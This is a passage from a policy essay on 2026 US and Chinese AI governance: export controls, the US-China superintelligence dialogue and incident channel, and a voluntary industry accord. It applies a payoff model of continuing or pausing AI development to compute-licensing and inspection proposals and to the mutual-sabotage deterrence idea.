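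The government treated OpenAI more gently. In late June two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, although Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". After further government testing, the company announced a public launch for 9 July.

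A White House official denied having cleared the launch and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited Trump's executive order of 2 June, which bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). So the request had no legal force. But OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, because it had just seen the Commerce Department use export law to force a competitor's best models off the market.

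The US government plainly wants AI capability, yet it restricted the release of models twice in one month. This is compatible with the continuation rule, because a delay of a few weeks sacrifices some revenue but almost no strategic value. An order aimed at foreigners may also have been meant to protect the American lead. The restrictions show that Washington was willing to delay releases, but they are much weaker evidence that it would accept slower training, since both companies remained free to work on their next models.

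### The answers of September

On 8 September, four days before Amodei published his essay, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause. He said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the race, and added, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. On 14 September President Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead. That month he also phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

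Beijing's first answer came from Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, who was asked about Amodei's essay, which had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The remarks that KPBS quotes do not address the pace of development, so they do not amount to a rejection of any slowdown. The state-run newspaper Global Times was blunter and called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its complaint had some force, because a Chinese official who accepted Amodei's terms would be agreeing to stay in second place.

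China's industry ministry wants about six times as much AI computing capacity in 2030 as in 2025, which suggests that Beijing does not expect to accept a tight cap.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

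Such a channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese officials might have only hours to decide whether it was an attack, and a call from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But the channel would reduce the harm from AI without reducing the amount of AI. In the continuation rule, it lowers D, which makes both states slightly more willing to carry on, much as Western safety equipment made the owners of Soviet-designed reactors more willing to keep running them.

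American officials moved quickly to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump told reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the US lead over China at a year or more and said he did not want to share American technology (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

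Three days later Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could persuade a company to postpone a dangerous training run, but these terms don't require the company to do so.

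### Guardrails in November

Trump sounded more open to regulation after Democrats won the midterm elections, but his position changed less than it seemed. In an interview broadcast on 8 November he said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was willing to work with Democrats on them. But he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reported. In September he had refused to slow down for a similar reason, that the United States would lose its lead.

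On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York about the coming dialogue between the United States and China. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He proposed no limit on training or compute. But shared testing methods would be useful if the two countries ever wanted such a limit, since they would first have to agree which models were dangerous.

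Six days later the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The dispute was still unresolved when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

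Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the meeting included this agreement. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that "we have to be careful".

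| Date in 2026 | American or joint measure | Legal force | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–30 June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Yes | Release |
| June and July | Request to hold back GPT-5.6 | No | Release |
| September | Dialogue and incident channel with China | No | Nothing |
| 29 September | White House accord | No | Nothing directly |
| 16 November | Rules on remote access to chips | Yes | Compute for Chinese companies |

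The only binding limit on compute was the one that Washington imposed on its rival.

### A rule for two states

Bessent and Trump gave different reasons for refusing to slow down, so different things could change their minds. The continuation rule can represent this difference if V depends on what the rival does.

In the earlier example, with R = 150, X = 0, C = 400 and D = 80, the state continued because 550 exceeded 480. Suppose the example's V of 400 applies while the rival continues. The state then stops only if V falls below 330.

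Suppose the state wants AI mainly because it fears its rival. If the rival stops, and the state can verify this, V falls to 100, the capability's value against all other dangers. The left side is then 250, so the state stops too. Bessent made this kind of argument when he said that China won't pause.

A state may instead value being ahead. If a lead is worth 400, V stays at 400 after the rival has stopped, and the state keeps its programme running. Trump reasoned like this when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Anthropic has made a more principled case for staying ahead, arguing that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules that govern it.

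A state that continues incurs 480 in costs and harm and earns 150, a net loss of 330. If it stops while its rival continues, it loses 400 in security. If both stop, a fearful state still loses 100 to other dangers, while a state that wanted only the lead loses nothing. If the state that wanted only the lead continues alone, it also gains a lead worth 400, which turns the loss of 330 into a gain of 70.

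| Motive and choice | Rival continues | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Fear, and the state continues | −330 | −330 |
| Fear, and the state stops | −400 | −100 |
| Desire to lead, and the state continues | −330 | +70 |
| Desire to lead, and the state stops | −400 | 0 |

A fearful state does best by doing whatever its rival does. Two such states would rather both stop than both continue, so if they continue, it is because neither is sure the other will stop. Two states that want to lead are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped.

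Verification can be decisive for the fearful state. If p is the probability that the rival has really stopped, then

V = 100p + 400(1 − p) = 400 − 300p.

V falls below 330 once p is above 23%. The threshold is low because in this example the state only just wanted to continue, and it rises quickly as the state's fear grows. Bessent said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", which suggests a V far above 400. If V were 4,000 with the rival continuing and 100 with it stopped, the state would need to be 94% sure that the rival would stop before stopping itself. A promise from Xi might be enough to make the state 23% sure, but reaching 94% would require inspectors.

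Perfect verification won't by itself stop a state that wants to lead, because learning that its rival has stopped doesn't lower V. The state must also face a penalty for continuing, or receive a reward for stopping, worth more than 70. Inspectors still matter, because nobody can punish a violation without finding it. If they would catch the state half the time, the penalty has to exceed 140.

China's position is harder than this symmetrical example suggests. If the United States is a year ahead and both countries stop, China stays a year behind and still faces the danger it fears. A freeze could therefore fail even if China wanted AI only for defence. Letting China catch up first would solve China's problem, but Trump has said he means to keep the lead.

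Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most people who want a complete pause want a mutual one. It quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. This answers the common objection that China would carry on while others stopped, but leaves open how to check compliance and what would persuade the leading country to sign.

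### Counting harm abroad

Raising D is one way to change the result. If each state's programme threatens harm of 80 at home and 80 in the rival's territory, each state may be ignoring half the harm it causes. An agreement that made each state pay for damage in the other would raise D to 160. The right side would then be 560 and the left 550, so both states would stop even without verification.

Neither government knows these numbers, and an official who wants to continue can choose a low estimate. Joint testing of the kind Bessent described could narrow the disagreement, though good results might reassure both sides and lower D. A serious accident would probably have more influence than any test, as Chernobyl did.

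### Licences and inspectors

A more developed proposal ties regulation to computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from the rules that several governments were then introducing for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that much training takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

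or about 2.9 million days of work for one chip. A developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips, which is too many to hide easily.

Belfield would tighten these rules in stages. Companies would first tell the government about each large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before starting. They would have to protect their models from theft. Regulators would audit the largest data centres and could later refuse to let a company release a model that had failed independent tests. The scheme could therefore slow training or delay release, and it would use compute mainly to enforce the rules.

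Auditors would not need to see what a company was computing. In a method that Belfield takes from earlier work by Shavit, they send a problem to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. Suppose a company secretly uses 5% of the chips in a data centre and auditors test 100 of them. The chance that they miss every one of the busy chips is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

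This works only for chips the auditors know about, so Belfield also wants a registry of every advanced chip and its owner.

An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would then check that countries were applying the rules. Under a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that complied could import the best chips. In the two-state rule, the inspections raise p and losing access to the best chips is the penalty. Belfield argues that the supply chain makes this practical. Many steps in making AI chips can be done by only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear suppliers control.

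The main technical objection is that computing power may become a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that better methods halve the computing needed every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the same model with an eighth as many chips, or about 3,600. Yet Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time, so that it would cover only a few of the largest systems. A country could then train what is now a dangerous model without reaching the threshold. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers found far better methods or could spread training across many small sites.

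A supporter could reply that new dangers usually appear first in the largest models, which gives everyone else time to prepare before smaller models pose the same dangers. This is a good answer to fears of an unexpected new capability, but it is less reassuring to a state whose rival could do serious damage with an older model.

Politics may be the bigger obstacle. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip restrictions partly to the idea of controlling AI through its hardware, and describes how China gradually became the main target. Beijing could see Belfield's treaty as the existing export controls with inspectors added. The threat to withhold chips is also weaker against Beijing because it has chosen to leave about 600,000 Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong.

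The reply is that China still needs foreign memory and chipmaking machines, and that inspectors would visit American data centres as well as Chinese ones. Inspecting American sites makes the proposal fairer to China but harder to win support for in Washington. Trump's order of 2 June rules out mandatory federal licences, and Kratsios has rejected anything resembling global governance. Belfield thought building these institutions might take decades.

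### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of restraint that needs no treaty. If one state seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, then attack its power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to build such an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

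This could restrain a state that wants to lead, which verification alone could not. Let s be the probability that sabotage destroys the project after the money has been spent. The state then expects only (1 − s) of its 550 in revenue and strategic value, and it stops if

550 × (1 − s) < 480,

which means that s has to be above about 13%. The threat doesn't have to be certain, at least when the stakes are this small.

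But the rivals must recognise the dangerous project in time, and from outside, a training run that could give one country control over the others may look much like one for a better office assistant. Acting too early would mean attacking an ordinary business, but if they wait too long, the finished model may already exist in several copies. The state under attack may also retaliate, and the states most likely to be involved have nuclear weapons.

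Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce these risks by making clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack and how attacks would escalate. They would put data centres far from cities and use inspections to show that a project was harmless, so nobody needed to sabotage it. They also think that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage rival projects, whether or not anyone adopts this as a policy. That seems right for spying and cyberattacks but much less certain for bombing, which a government might threaten but not dare to carry out.

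The threat of sabotage also deters a state less the more it wants to lead. If officials think a lead is worth 4,000, the state stops only if it expects sabotage to succeed at least 88% of the time. Few governments could convince a rival of that, and one that tried would probably have to demonstrate its ability to carry out sabotage. Inspections would help here too, but they would require the same access to data centres that Washington and Beijing have so far shown no sign of granting each other.
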